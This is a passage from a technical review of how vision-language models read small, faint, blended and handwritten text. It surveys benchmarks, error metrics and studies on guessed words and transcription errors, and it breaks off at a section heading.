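Models can guess words from context, as they did with the speech bubble in HumanSightBench, so a test built on words would make the smallest readable size seem smaller than it is. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives examples from DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM specialised in transcription. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Given strings of random letters, it produced neither the right letters nor real words.

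*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to editions of ancient Greek texts. It swaps or scrambles characters within words and checks whether the model transcribes the altered text as printed or replaces it with a likely word.

Tests that use random codes tend to underestimate how well a model reads everyday text. People rarely need a model to read random strings, and a model will often get ordinary words right at sizes where it fails on codes. These tests are therefore too strict for shop signs, but they are a better match for batch numbers, phone numbers, doses and number plates, where the surrounding words don't reveal a missing character.

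### From a single code to a crowded image

The exam leaves out much of what makes small text hard in practice, because each image contains one sharp label marked by a red ring. In a photo of a pharmacy shelf, the model has to find the right label among hundreds.

In a study of objects and symbols, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, separated the effect of size from the effect of crowding. They measured size as the number of tokens that a target spans on each side, which is

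$$S = \frac{ms}{t}$$

where $m$ is the target's size in original pixels, $s$ is the scale after any shrinking and $t$ is the width of a token in pixels. They then added content while keeping $S$ fixed. When they packed eight pieces of an architectural drawing into one request, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 77% to 47%, even though the symbols were no smaller.

Crowding affects newer models less. With targets one and a half tokens wide, GPT-5.6 could handle about 130 per request before it missed more than a tenth of them, and GPT-6.1 could handle at least 300. Gemini 3.8 could handle about 16, and Gemini 4 at least 40. These tests used symbols, so they don't show how much crowding raises the smallest readable text size. But they suggest that a threshold measured on an otherwise empty canvas will be too low for a busy page, by an amount that depends on the model.

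Vohra and Xu ran into this problem when they used their results to predict which photos would cause trouble. From the sizes Claude and Gemini could read, they predicted that a detail 16 pixels high would remain legible in at least 96% of 601 questions about large photos. Yet sending close-ups as well raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Most of the questions were about objects, and recognising an object may take more pixels than recognising a letter.

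The task also affects how large the letters need to be. In Shi's experiment with paragraphs, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed most of the key phrases at 15 pixels, but it got only 64% of questions right when answering directly from the image. It needed 24-pixel characters to reach 81%. Most of its wrong answers were other names or phrases from the same paragraph, so it had usually read the text and picked the wrong part. A character size large enough for transcription can therefore be too small for a system that asks the model a question, such as whether a label lists peanuts.

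*FICO-BENCH* seems to show the opposite. It tested 14 models on images of long documents, and accuracy fell sharply as the text got denser or the resolution lower, but question answering held up better than transcription. The two studies probably disagree because they measure success differently. Every wrong letter counts against a full transcription, while some questions can be answered from the gist. Shi counted a transcription as successful if it contained the answer, even if it had errors elsewhere.

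### Small text in real video

Handheld video adds motion blur, glare and compression. Tang and Shin (2026) measured their combined effect in *Hawkeye* by asking people to film packaging, books and other household objects while walking backwards for about eight seconds. Each video starts with a clear close-up, which provides the transcription, and the same words then shrink until they are hard or impossible to read. The final test has 1,331 frames from 224 videos, and a person checked the transcriptions.

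Text in later frames is often too unclear for software to measure, so the team estimated its height. They measured the median height of the words in the first frame and scaled it by the change in the object's size. If the words are 28 pixels high at first and the object shrinks to half its width and height, the estimate is 14 pixels. Across the dataset, the median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first sampled frame to 10.9 in the last.

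Tang and Shin scored the words in each transcription regardless of their order. Their F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the true words that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a label has ten words and a model writes eight, six of them correctly, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.6 and the score is 0.67.

Scores began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels high. On clean computer-generated letter charts, most of the same models still read at least 90% of characters correctly down to about 5 pixels. Below that, accuracy fell sharply. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% of characters correctly and GPT-5 read 11%.

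The 4-billion-parameter version of Hawkeye, which the team trained for this task, scored 0.89 on the clear opening frames and 0.73 across all frames. The traditional OCR tools EasyOCR and Tesseract scored only 0.30 and 0.16 across all frames. The best general models, Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K2.6, scored between 0.72 and 0.73 on the videos and a smaller set of photos combined. The larger Hawkeye model matched them overall, with 0.73, and beat them by 4 to 6 points on video frames with text of 20 pixels or less.

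Errors also changed with text height. The table shows the share of words in a model's output that were not in the true text, and the share of frames on which the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

| Model | Absent words, above 20 pixels | Absent words, 20 pixels or less | Endless repetition, above 20 pixels | Endless repetition, 20 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.9% | 26.5% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
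| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 21.4% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's figures look better partly because it returned nothing on 14.5% of the frames with small text. The prompt told models to do this when they could read none of the text. Claude models are missing from the comparison because they declined to reproduce long passages from copyrighted books in the test set.

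The gap between 20 pixels in video and 5 on clean charts probably overstates the effect of blur and compression. Tang and Shin measured the height of whole words, and a word with both a "d" and a "p" is about a third taller than a capital letter, so 20 pixels may correspond to a cap height of about 15. The 20-pixel figure is also a median. A cereal box with that median can have ingredients in much smaller print, and the model loses points for every word it misses there. Video scoring also requires whole words, while chart scoring gives credit for single characters.

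Each video has one transcription for all its frames, so a model can lose points for words that no person could read in the last frame. Tang and Shin did not show people the later frames without the close-up, which would be needed to find out how often this happens.

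## Testing faint text and text blended into a scene

A model can fail to read even large letters if they don't stand out from their surroundings. Researchers use "low contrast" both for faint text, such as the print on the faded receipt, and for text blended into a scene. In blended text, the light and dark areas may differ strongly, but each letter is made up of many small objects with their own edges and colours. A test should measure the two separately because shrinking an image, for example, makes faint strokes fainter but can make a blended word easier to read.

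### Contrast and spatial frequency

Contrast measures how much the light and dark parts of a pattern differ, relative to their overall brightness. If the lightest part has brightness $L_{\max}$ and the darkest has $L_{\min}$, a common definition is

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}$$

Black ink on white paper has a contrast close to 1. The receipt in the kitchen photograph, with pixel values of 200 for the strokes and 220 for the paper, has a contrast of 20/420, or about 0.05. Halving the image's width and height cuts this to about 0.02. Pixel values are only roughly proportional to light, so a careful tester would convert them to light intensity first. Because the formula ignores hue, red letters on an equally bright green background have a contrast of zero, though most people can read them. For coloured text, testers can use ΔE, a measure of how different two colours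 look.

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats in a given distance. If strokes and the gaps between them are each 2 pixels wide, the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, which is 0.25 cycles per pixel. Strokes and gaps of 50 pixels give 0.01 cycles per pixel. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies. The low frequencies carry its broad light and dark areas, and the high frequencies carry edges and texture. Blurring removes the high frequencies first. So does shrinking, because a smaller image has too few pixels to show fine detail.

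Small print consists mostly of high frequencies. Blended letters consist mostly of low ones, with the high frequencies of the scene on top.

### How faint a pattern can a model detect?

Vision scientists test people by showing them a pattern of one frequency and lowering its contrast. The threshold is the contrast at which a person reports the pattern half the time, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so someone who needs a contrast of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 100. People are most sensitive to patterns with about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of their field of view, and they need more contrast to see broader or finer patterns. A little finger at arm's length covers roughly one degree.

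Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this test on eight open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each image was a 256 by 256 pixel square of random noise, filtered to leave a single band of frequencies, at one of 160 contrast levels. The team asked whether the image contained a pattern, in 25 different wordings, and showed ten images for each combination of frequency, contrast and wording. They then fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast $c$:

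$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the contrast at which the curve rises, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. The threshold is the contrast where $P(c) = 1/2$, which is $\alpha(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$.

No model matched the human curve in both shape and height. Correlation with the human curve, where 1 means an identical shape, ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but the 3B model also tied for the largest overall error. Four of the eight errors were nearly identical, which would be expected if those models were so insensitive that almost the whole human curve counted as error. The models were generally less sensitive than people to broad patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones.

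Weak sensitivity to broad patterns would help to explain why models miss blended letters, but the curves are a shaky basis for that conclusion. A model has no viewing distance, so the team assumed 64 pixels per degree. Halving that figure would shift every model's curve sideways by a factor of two and change the correlations. The formula also gives zero at zero contrast, as if models never said "yes" to a blank image. A model that tends to say "yes" will therefore look more sensitive than it is. A standard correction is to measure the share $g$ of "yes" answers on blank images and fit

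$$P(c) = g + (1-g)\left(1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right)$$

The wording of the question also mattered, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. Some of this is understandable, since one version asks about "a noise" and another about "a composition". Noticing a pattern is also much easier than reading a letter.

### Faint letters

Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, had four older open models read single words in shades of grey on white, at several font sizes. Accuracy rose from low to high over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range lay depended on both the model and the font size.

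A benchmark with only one level of faintness can therefore mislead. If that level falls between the thresholds of two nearly equal models, their scores will be very different. A safer test is the eye exam with contrast varied instead of size. The tester keeps the random codes, fixes the cap height well above the readable size, and lowers the contrast in steps. Since the threshold depends on size, the tester should repeat this at two or three heights. If the service shrinks the image, the contrast in the reduced copy is what matters. Ide and colleagues do not report how well people read each level.

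Faint text might also lead a model to rely on whatever else is easy to see, such as a bold heading on a pale form. Ide and colleagues tested this with 100 questions about short passages, printing one wrong but related word in black and fading the rest of the passage. As the text faded, the share of IDEFICS2-8B's answers that contained the black word rose from 24% to 36%. But that model could hardly do the task, with an average F1 score of about 0.05. Qwen2-VL-7B, the only one of the four models that read the passages well (about 0.74), went from 4% to 6%, a difference of two questions. So there is little evidence yet that a model that reads well makes this mistake.

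### Letters formed by a scene

The best evidence on blended text comes from SquintBench, the 1,076 moderation images that Peng and colleagues collected. Most are profile pictures, and 1,035 of them contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters. Six human readers scored 98.6 ANLS, while Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, scored 24.4 and three commercial models scored lower. The table gives their scores, the number of images each failed on, and the main kinds of failure.

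| Model | ANLS | Chinese characters only | Latin letters only | Images failed | Wrong text | "Cannot read" message | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 744 | 307 | 0 | 437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 816 | 371 | 0 | 445 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 947 | 365 | 561 | 19 |

GPT-6 Astra scores lowest but arguably fails most safely. In more than half of its failures, it returned a message that it could not read the text or view the image, so a screening system could send those images to a person. When Claude and Gemini failed, they most often returned an empty answer, which is also the correct answer for an image without text.

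All three models did better on Latin letters than on Chinese characters, so part of the gap between the models and people reflects the mix of scripts. Peng and colleagues gathered these images as examples of real failures, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

The human score may depend on having time to look. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a similar set, IlluChar, which hides digits, letters and Chinese characters in generated scenes and in noise textures. Ten people with unlimited time read 99% of the characters in scenes, and all of them squinted or moved back from the screen without being told to. When the same people saw each image for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%. They may have remembered some images from the first round, which would make 60% too high. Six models read 3% to 5% of the characters in scenes, compared with 88%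 to 98% of the same kinds of characters on plain white.

When Tu and colleagues asked models to imagine blurring the image and viewing it from afar, scores on scenes barely improved. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 3.8% to 3.9% and GPT-5.2's from 3.3% to 4.2%. In a *GestaltBench* example, GPT-4o was given a similar prompt and found the word "Faith" in a picture of a park. But white ornaments on a pink bench formed the letters, so the model may have found the word without the prompt.

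### Where the letters get lost

Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on Qwen3.5-9B's encoder. The classifiers were good at detecting hidden text but scored at most 0.718 at identifying its characters. Their input was the average of the features from the whole image, so it mostly described the scenery.

The team therefore tried averaging only the patches that lay on the letters' strokes, which raised the score for identifying characters to 0.774 in the encoder's 18th layer. Because the choice of patches could itself have revealed a letter's outline, they also moved the same set of patches to another part of the image, which preserved the outline but missed the letter. The score fell to 0.649. Random patches from the area around the text gave 0.684. The encoder therefore holds more information about each letter than the earlier average showed, but extracting it requires knowing which patches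 cover the strokes. The later step that merges four patches into one token changed the scores by at most 0.018, so it is not the cause of the failure.

A score of 0.774 is still modest, but these classifiers are simple. A low score shows that the information is hard to extract, though it may be present.

### Texture, tokens or contrast?

Earlier studies had found that shrinking or blurring an image makes blended text easier for models to read. Peng and colleagues compared three possible reasons why the unaltered images are harder. Fine texture might hide the letters, the image might produce too many tokens for the model to find the relevant ones, or the letters might have too little contrast. To separate these causes at least partly, the team altered the SquintBench images in different ways and measured how well Qwen3.5-9B read the text.

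| Change to the image | ANLS |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4 |
| Local contrast raised, texture kept | 25.9 |
| Texture smoothed, edges of letters kept | 32.2 |
| Brightness reduced to three levels | 37.2 |
| Blur, same number of tokens | 39.3 |
| 64 tokens | 29.2 |
| 64 tokens and a stronger blur | 67.0 |
| Middle frequencies removed, fine texture kept | 11.2 |

Contrast is the easiest explanation to reject, because raising it while keeping the texture did not help, and the other two changes that affected contrast helped only when they also flattened texture. *SemVink* found similar evidence, though on a single image, where nearly every attempt to reveal a hidden "New York" by adjusting brightness and contrast failed.

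Peng and colleagues conclude that fine texture is a major cause of the failures and that the number of tokens may contribute. Blurring the images left the number of tokens unchanged and raised the score by 5 to 14 points at every strength they tried. Reducing the typical image from about 400 tokens to 64 raised it by less than 3 points. With the number held at 64, a stronger blur added almost 38 points. They can't fully separate the two causes, because reducing an image to 64 tokens also removes some detail.

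Their results suggest that texture is not the whole problem. If it were, a strong enough blur should work at any number of tokens, but with the original number, no blur brought the score above about 41. The size of the letters, measured in tokens, may be the other factor. Going from 400 tokens to 64 makes each letter span 40% as many tokens in each direction, which brings very large letters closer to the size of ordinary print.

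An experiment by Tu and colleagues supports this idea, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B each original image along with three copies blurred by different amounts. The model read 42.8% of the largest characters when the copies stayed at full size, and 77.2% when the team also shrank each copy and placed it on a white canvas of the original size. For the smallest characters, shrinking made almost no difference (91.2% against 92.0%).

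Shrinking can't have helped by removing texture, because the blur had already removed more. The strongest blur left at most 6 cycles across the image, while the shrunken copy, at 100 pixels wide, can hold up to 50. The canvas kept the total number of tokens the same, but the size of the letters and the amount of blank space around them changed. The blank space could also help, by leaving fewer tokens with any content. A tester could separate these effects by drawing plain black letters on white and varying only their size.

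IlluChar comes close to such a test. On a plain white background, GPT-5.2 read 77.2% of the largest characters and 99.3% of the medium ones. But the large group seems to contain only single characters, while the other groups contain longer strings. A single "O" is easy to confuse with a zero at any size, so size may not explain the whole gap.

These experiments suggest a way to sort failures by cause. For each image that a model misreads, the tester makes one copy with higher contrast and several smaller copies. If higher contrast helps, the strokes were probably too faint. If shrinking helps, the letters were probably blended into the scene. Several sizes are necessary because too much shrinking destroys the letters. Liu and colleagues tested a range of strengths for both shrinking and blurring and got the best results in the middle of the range.

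### Sharp text over soft text

Text can also make other text harder to read. İncidelen and colleagues showed this with images that each contain two phrases, such as one where sharp outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" over soft shading that spells "HAPPY HUMAN". At 512 by 512 pixels, people read both phrases exactly in 96.0% of the images. The six models, which included versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, read 80% to 100% of the outlined phrases but almost none of the shaded ones.

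At 64 by 64 pixels, the result reversed. Neither people nor models could read any of the outlined phrases, but people read 98.7% of the shaded ones and the models read between 93.7% and 100%. The models can therefore read shaded phrases in a small image, but something about the full-size image prevents them from doing so.

The sharp outlines seem the likely cause, but İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shaded phrases alone at full size. If models failed on those too, the outlines would not be the cause, and the size or softness of the letters would be a better explanation. The images also use a single font and contain only English text.

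A model may need more than one view of an image to read all of its text. The team mentions watermarks and stamps as everyday cases of overlapping text. Suppose a contract has a large, pale "VOID" behind its clauses. A model might be able to read the clauses only at full size and the watermark only in a smaller copy. A test should therefore score each text separately and record which copy the model read it in.

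Some overlapping text belongs in a separate category from blended text. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut Chinese characters apart and recombined the pieces. They also printed the two halves of English words on top of each other, one in red and one in green. The text was neither faint nor soft, and people read all of it. The best model, with the most helpful of several prompts, read 5.2% of the Chinese phrases and 20% of the English words. Models seem to have trouble working out which strokes belong together, and grouping these images with low-contrast text would hide that reason for the failures.

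### Does shrinking restore 99% accuracy?

*SemVink* makes the strongest claim for shrinking images. It tested 11 models on HC-Bench, which includes hidden objects as well as hidden words. When asked directly about full-size images, no model found more than 1.8% of the words. The abstract states that shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy above 99%. The detailed results for words are slightly lower, averaging 97% and ranging from 91% to 100% across models.

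Peng and colleagues ran newer models on the same 56 word images and got very different results. They replaced each image with a copy resized to one eighth of its width and height, or to 40 by 40 pixels. The table shows their results for HC-Bench (in percent) and SquintBench (in ANLS).

| Model | HC-Bench, original | HC-Bench, one eighth | HC-Bench, 40 × 40 | SquintBench, original | SquintBench, one eighth | SquintBench, 40 × 40 |
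|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 33.9 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Shrinking the images helped every model on HC-Bench, but the best score was only 33.9%, or 19 of the 56 images. Models are unlikely to have become so much worse at this in a year, so the difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the test.

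Hints are the most likely cause of the high scores on small images. When a model failed to answer the direct question, *SemVink* allowed a follow-up question that named the answer, such as whether "POLO" was in the image. The paper does not report how many successes on small images followed a hint. Hints barely helped at full size, so they did not produce the high scores alone. But a vague shape in a small image, together with the right word, could be enough for a model to agree.

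The result for LLaVA-1.5-7B makes this more plausible. This small, early model scored 91% on HC-Bench's words, half of which are not in Latin script. The faint-text study by Ide and colleagues tested two models of the same size from the next LLaVA version, and both could hardly answer questions about English passages (F1 about 0.05). It would be surprising if their predecessor could read hidden Chinese almost without error, even though recognising one word is easier than reading a passage.

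The choice of size could account for some of the gap. *SemVink* gives a range of sizes and does not say whether each image had one attempt or several. Extra attempts can raise the score considerably. When Liu and colleagues showed a model seven processed versions of each image with a hidden word, its most common answer was right for 23% of the images, but at least one of the seven answers was right for 43%. Peng and colleagues used fixed sizes, which did not suit every image. Shrinking HC-Bench's largest images to one eighth leaves them at about 180 pixels, which is outside *SemVink*'s range, and a 40 by 40 copy squashes any picture that isn't square. The better size also differed between the two test sets. Most models did best on HC-Bench with the one-eighth copy, while the Qwen models and Gemini did far better on SquintBench with the 40 by 40 copy.

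Newer models may also be less likely to guess. For 750 of the 1,076 images in the 40 by 40 copies of SquintBench, GPT-6 Astra replied that it could not read the text or view the image. Peng and colleagues do not report how often it gave such replies on HC-Bench.

A smaller difference is that the software that prepares images for the model enlarged Peng and colleagues' reduced copies to about 256 by 256 pixels, which gives 64 tokens. This probably did little harm, because enlarging an image does not restore the texture lost in shrinking it.

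Human scores give another reason to doubt that the 2025 result measures reading. *SemVink* reports no reading test with people. Peng and colleagues had two people try the 56 word images, with squinting allowed. The two recovered 35.7% on average, about the same as Gemini with the one-eighth copy. Two readers are too few to establish a limit for people, and they might have done better with the small copies. But their score suggests that many of HC-Bench's images are hard for people too.

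Shrinking the image helps with much blended text, and on the two-layer images it restores almost everything. But the 99% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much shrinking helps a model that gets no hints. A rerun could settle this with little work, since there are only 56 images. It would test both the 2025 models and the newer ones on identical files, at one size chosen beforehand and without hints, and show the same small copies to people who know the scripts.

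## Testing handwriting and checking for guessed words

Even large, dark, sharp handwriting can be hard to read because letter shapes vary. One person's "u" can look like another's "n", and a hurried "rn" can look like an "m". Choosing the most likely word resolves most of these cases, but it fails for unusual names, misspellings and doses. For example, a model may read "call Anja" as "call Anna". A handwriting test should therefore measure how much a model gets wrong and how many of its errors are guesses, meaning words that fit the context but are not on the page.

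The usual measure of error is the character error rate (CER), which divides the Levenshtein distance $d$ between the model's output and the true text by the number of characters $N$ in the true text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{d}{N}$$

CER can exceed 100% when a model writes far too much, unlike the error used in ANLS, which is divided by the length of the longer of the two texts.

### Students' mistakes

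Guo, Zhang and Jiang released 77,572 images of handwritten English, Chinese and mathematics with *OmniHandwritingOCR* (August 2026). Much of the mathematics comes from more than 6,000 real answer sheets. The researchers tested 13 systems, including general models such as GPT-4o and small models specialised in transcription. The table gives similarity scores from 0 to 100, calculated like ANLS but without the rule that scores poor transcriptions as zero.

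| Task | Images | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 11,859 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 85.0 (Nanonets-OCR2-3B) |
| Chinese text | 12,529 | 60.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| Single-line formulas | 15,096 | 52.0 | 74.2 | 93.6 (Kimi-VL-A3B) |
| Multi-line formulas, easy | 9,601 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 88.8 (Kimi-VL-A3B) |
| Multi-line formulas, medium | 15,488 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 73.8 (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
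| Multi-line formulas, hard | 12,999 | 29.6 | 50.5 | 55.8 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |

These scores are a poor guide to how well models read ordinary handwriting, because models helped to choose the images. The team ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on about 160,000 public images and discarded those it read easily, which left 46,000. This filtering also puts it at a disadvantage against the other systems. For the answer sheets, GPT-4o's reading errors made up half of the difficulty score, so part of its fall from 71.2 to 29.6 comes from how difficulty was scored. But the hard formulas are harder for other models too, and those from the answer sheets are about three times as long as the easy ones. The set has no human scores, and the models tested on it are well behind current ones. *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of handwritten text, tables and formulas, includes human baselines. The best of its 18 models scored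 71.85%.

OmniHandwritingOCR is most useful for its transcriptions of the answer sheets, which keep every mistake the student made and leave out anything crossed out. Guo and colleagues compared models' output with these transcriptions and found that models corrected students' errors and added steps the students had skipped. If a student writes "7 × 8 = 54" and a model transcribes it as "7 × 8 = 56", the transcription hides the mistake from the teacher, and software that marks it will give the student full credit.

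The paper gives examples of these corrections but doesn't count them. It treats CERs above 100%, such as DeepSeek-VL2's 133.9% on Chinese text, as a sign of invented content, but repeating one line or adding formatting can also produce such a score. A more direct test would list the writers' mistakes and record whether the model keeps, corrects or otherwise changes each one. A misread stroke will seldom happen to produce the right correction, so a high share of corrections is good evidence of guessing.

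### Historical manuscripts

Old letters and records have unfamiliar spelling as well as unfamiliar handwriting, so the words a model would guess are often wrong. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 155 collections of historical documents into a set of 99,491 pages. They used most of them to train a small model, also called CHURRO, and kept 1,170 for the final test. The scores again measure similarity from 0 to 100.

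| System | Printed pages | Handwritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| CHURRO (3 billion parameters) | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Azure OCR (traditional) | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 69.8 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 30.4 |

Every system did worse on handwriting than on print, but the two halves of the test cover different languages. On the ten languages that appear in both, Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse on handwriting, averaging about 63 compared with 78 on print. Chinese was an exception. Gemini scored 74.6 on handwritten Chinese and only 6.6 on printed Chinese, where many of the images are two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text, so a difficult layout can evidently lower scores more than handwriting does. Gemini may have a small advantage because the team used it to suggest corrections to faulty reference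 transcriptions, then reviewed its suggestions.

To see what kinds of errors the models made, the team examined 50 transcriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model they built CHURRO from. It had invented substantial content in 36% of them. When it could not read an 18th-century Dutch letter, for example, it wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). The team found no such content in CHURRO's transcriptions, but with a sample of 50, they could easily have missed a true rate of around 5%.

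Newer models still make many errors on handwriting. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested systems on 453 images, 290 of them from the CHURRO collection. On handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 28.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 31.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's CER would equal a similarity of 71.5 if no output were longer than the true text. That figure can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.6 to measure progress, because the pages differ and METATR ignores capitalisation.

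Results also depend heavily on whose handwriting is in the test. On ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate (CER) of 5.0%, while CHURRO, which had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro on historical manuscripts, had a CER of 106.9%. To know how well a model will read its documents, an archive or hospital has to test the model on a sample of them.

### What a handwriting font measures

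A handwriting font lets researchers change the shapes of letters without changing the words. In a March 2026 study of questions presented as images, Sun and colleagues showed models the same questions in an ordinary font, the same font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font. Accuracy varied by up to 38 percentage points depending on the style. The handwriting font was the only style that lowered accuracy on average, and its effect was statistically significant in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

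Misreading alone does not seem to explain the loss, because the two models that transcribed text in this font made few errors (a CER of 0.5% to 1.7%). Questions with more misread words were also not significantly more likely to get a wrong answer. But with only 50 questions transcribed per combination and few errors found, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed, and one misread digit is enough to make the answer to a maths problem wrong.

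The team attributes models' generally worse performance on images to less reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average in reply to a maths problem given as text, but only 32 when the same problem came as an image. Less reasoning could also explain part of the handwriting font's effect, if that font shortens replies more than an ordinary one does. Whatever the cause, accuracy on questions in a handwriting font is a poor measure of reading, so testers who want to measure reading should ask for a transcription.

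### Making the likely word wrong

Guessing is easiest to detect when the page contains unlikely text. *Reading or Guessing?*, the May 2026 study of Ancient Greek and Arabic, compared five open VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on text with altered characters or a changed word order. The team rendered the text as clean images and scored each transcription against the altered version. The table shows how much the median CER rose at the strongest level of alteration, in percentage points.

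| Alteration | Greek, VLMs | Greek, traditional OCR | Arabic, VLMs | Arabic, traditional OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.0 to 1.7 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| Characters | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Changing the word order made little difference, so these models apparently rely more on vocabulary than on sentence context. Altering characters reduced accuracy more for every VLM than for either traditional system. This could be because VLMs replace odd words with familiar ones, but unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for them to copy, and Arabic letters change shape when their neighbours change. Counting how often the transcription contains the original, unaltered word would be a better test of whether VLMs are substituting familiar words.

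The team also tested whether models were using the image when they made mistakes on real scans, by comparing how likely each piece of the output was with and without the image. If the image makes little difference, the model would probably have written the same thing without it. In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than its confusions of similar letters did, as one would expect of guesses. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. When a model outputs a real word that is wrong, it may therefore have misread the image rather than guessed from context.

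These texts were printed, but a tester could run the same test on handwriting by asking several people to copy pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "call Anna at five" and "call Anja at five". Someone should check the copies, because people also correct odd words as they write. If a model reads 95% of the likely words and 70% of the unlikely ones, context accounts for roughly 25 points of its score on likely words. The two words in a pair should be about equally hard to write and read, or the gap will also reflect their shapes.

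Handwritten random codes would remove the context altogether, as the printed ones did in the test of readable size.

### When a low error rate hides a serious error

Like ANLS, CER can be excellent even when the one detail that matters is wrong. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, July 2026) describes this problem in documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The researchers ran VLMs and traditional OCR systems on 175 pages scanned from microfilm. Most of the text is typewritten, with some handwritten notes, but the scans are so poor that many letters are uncertain. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive, so a changed name could point them to the wrong person.

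The VLMs had clearly lower median CERs than the traditional systems. Qwen 3.6, with its reasoning mode on, had a median of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen's mean CER was higher, at 11.17% compared with DocTR's 10.23%, because it read most pages almost perfectly but failed badly on a few, which a test that reports only the median would miss.

Some of the VLMs' most serious errors barely affected either figure. The models swapped one person's name for another's, and one country for another, usually where the original was perfectly legible. They added people to lists of names. They also corrected some misspellings but not others. Qwen corrected "avejas" (a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees) but kept "permamentes".

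The prompt instructed the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything they could not read. Several VLMs still produced plausible words for a patch with no readable text. The words differed between models, which suggests that the models generated likely words instead of reading them. The prompt may have encouraged this a little, since it also described the page as a document from the dictatorship.

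Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their study can't show how common each kind is. They propose that future tests mark the names, dates and other key details on each page and score those separately. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a handwritten ward note has 400 characters and includes the line "Jean Moran, 0.5 mg lorazepam at night". Model A writes "Joan Moran, 5 mg lorazepam at night" and gets everything else right. Model B transcribes that line perfectly but misspells 12 other words by one letter each. Model A would score better on character errors, with 3 against Model B's 12, despite getting the name wrong and making the dose ten times too high.

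| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits needed | 3 | 12 |
| CER | 0.75% | 3% |
| Words that are not in the note | 2 | 12 |
| Real words, names or numbers that are not in the note | 2 | 0 |
| Key details correct (name, drug, dose, time) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Model A's CER is a quarter of model B's, but its transcript has the wrong patient and ten times the correct dose. Counting every transcribed word that is not in the note doesn't help, because it penalises model B's harmless misspellings. Counting only the real words, names and numbers that are not in the note is useful, because a reader or a spell-checker will miss those errors. But in this count, writing "the" for "a" is as serious an error as writing "Joan" for "Jean", so the score for key details is still needed.

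### Omission, guess or abstention

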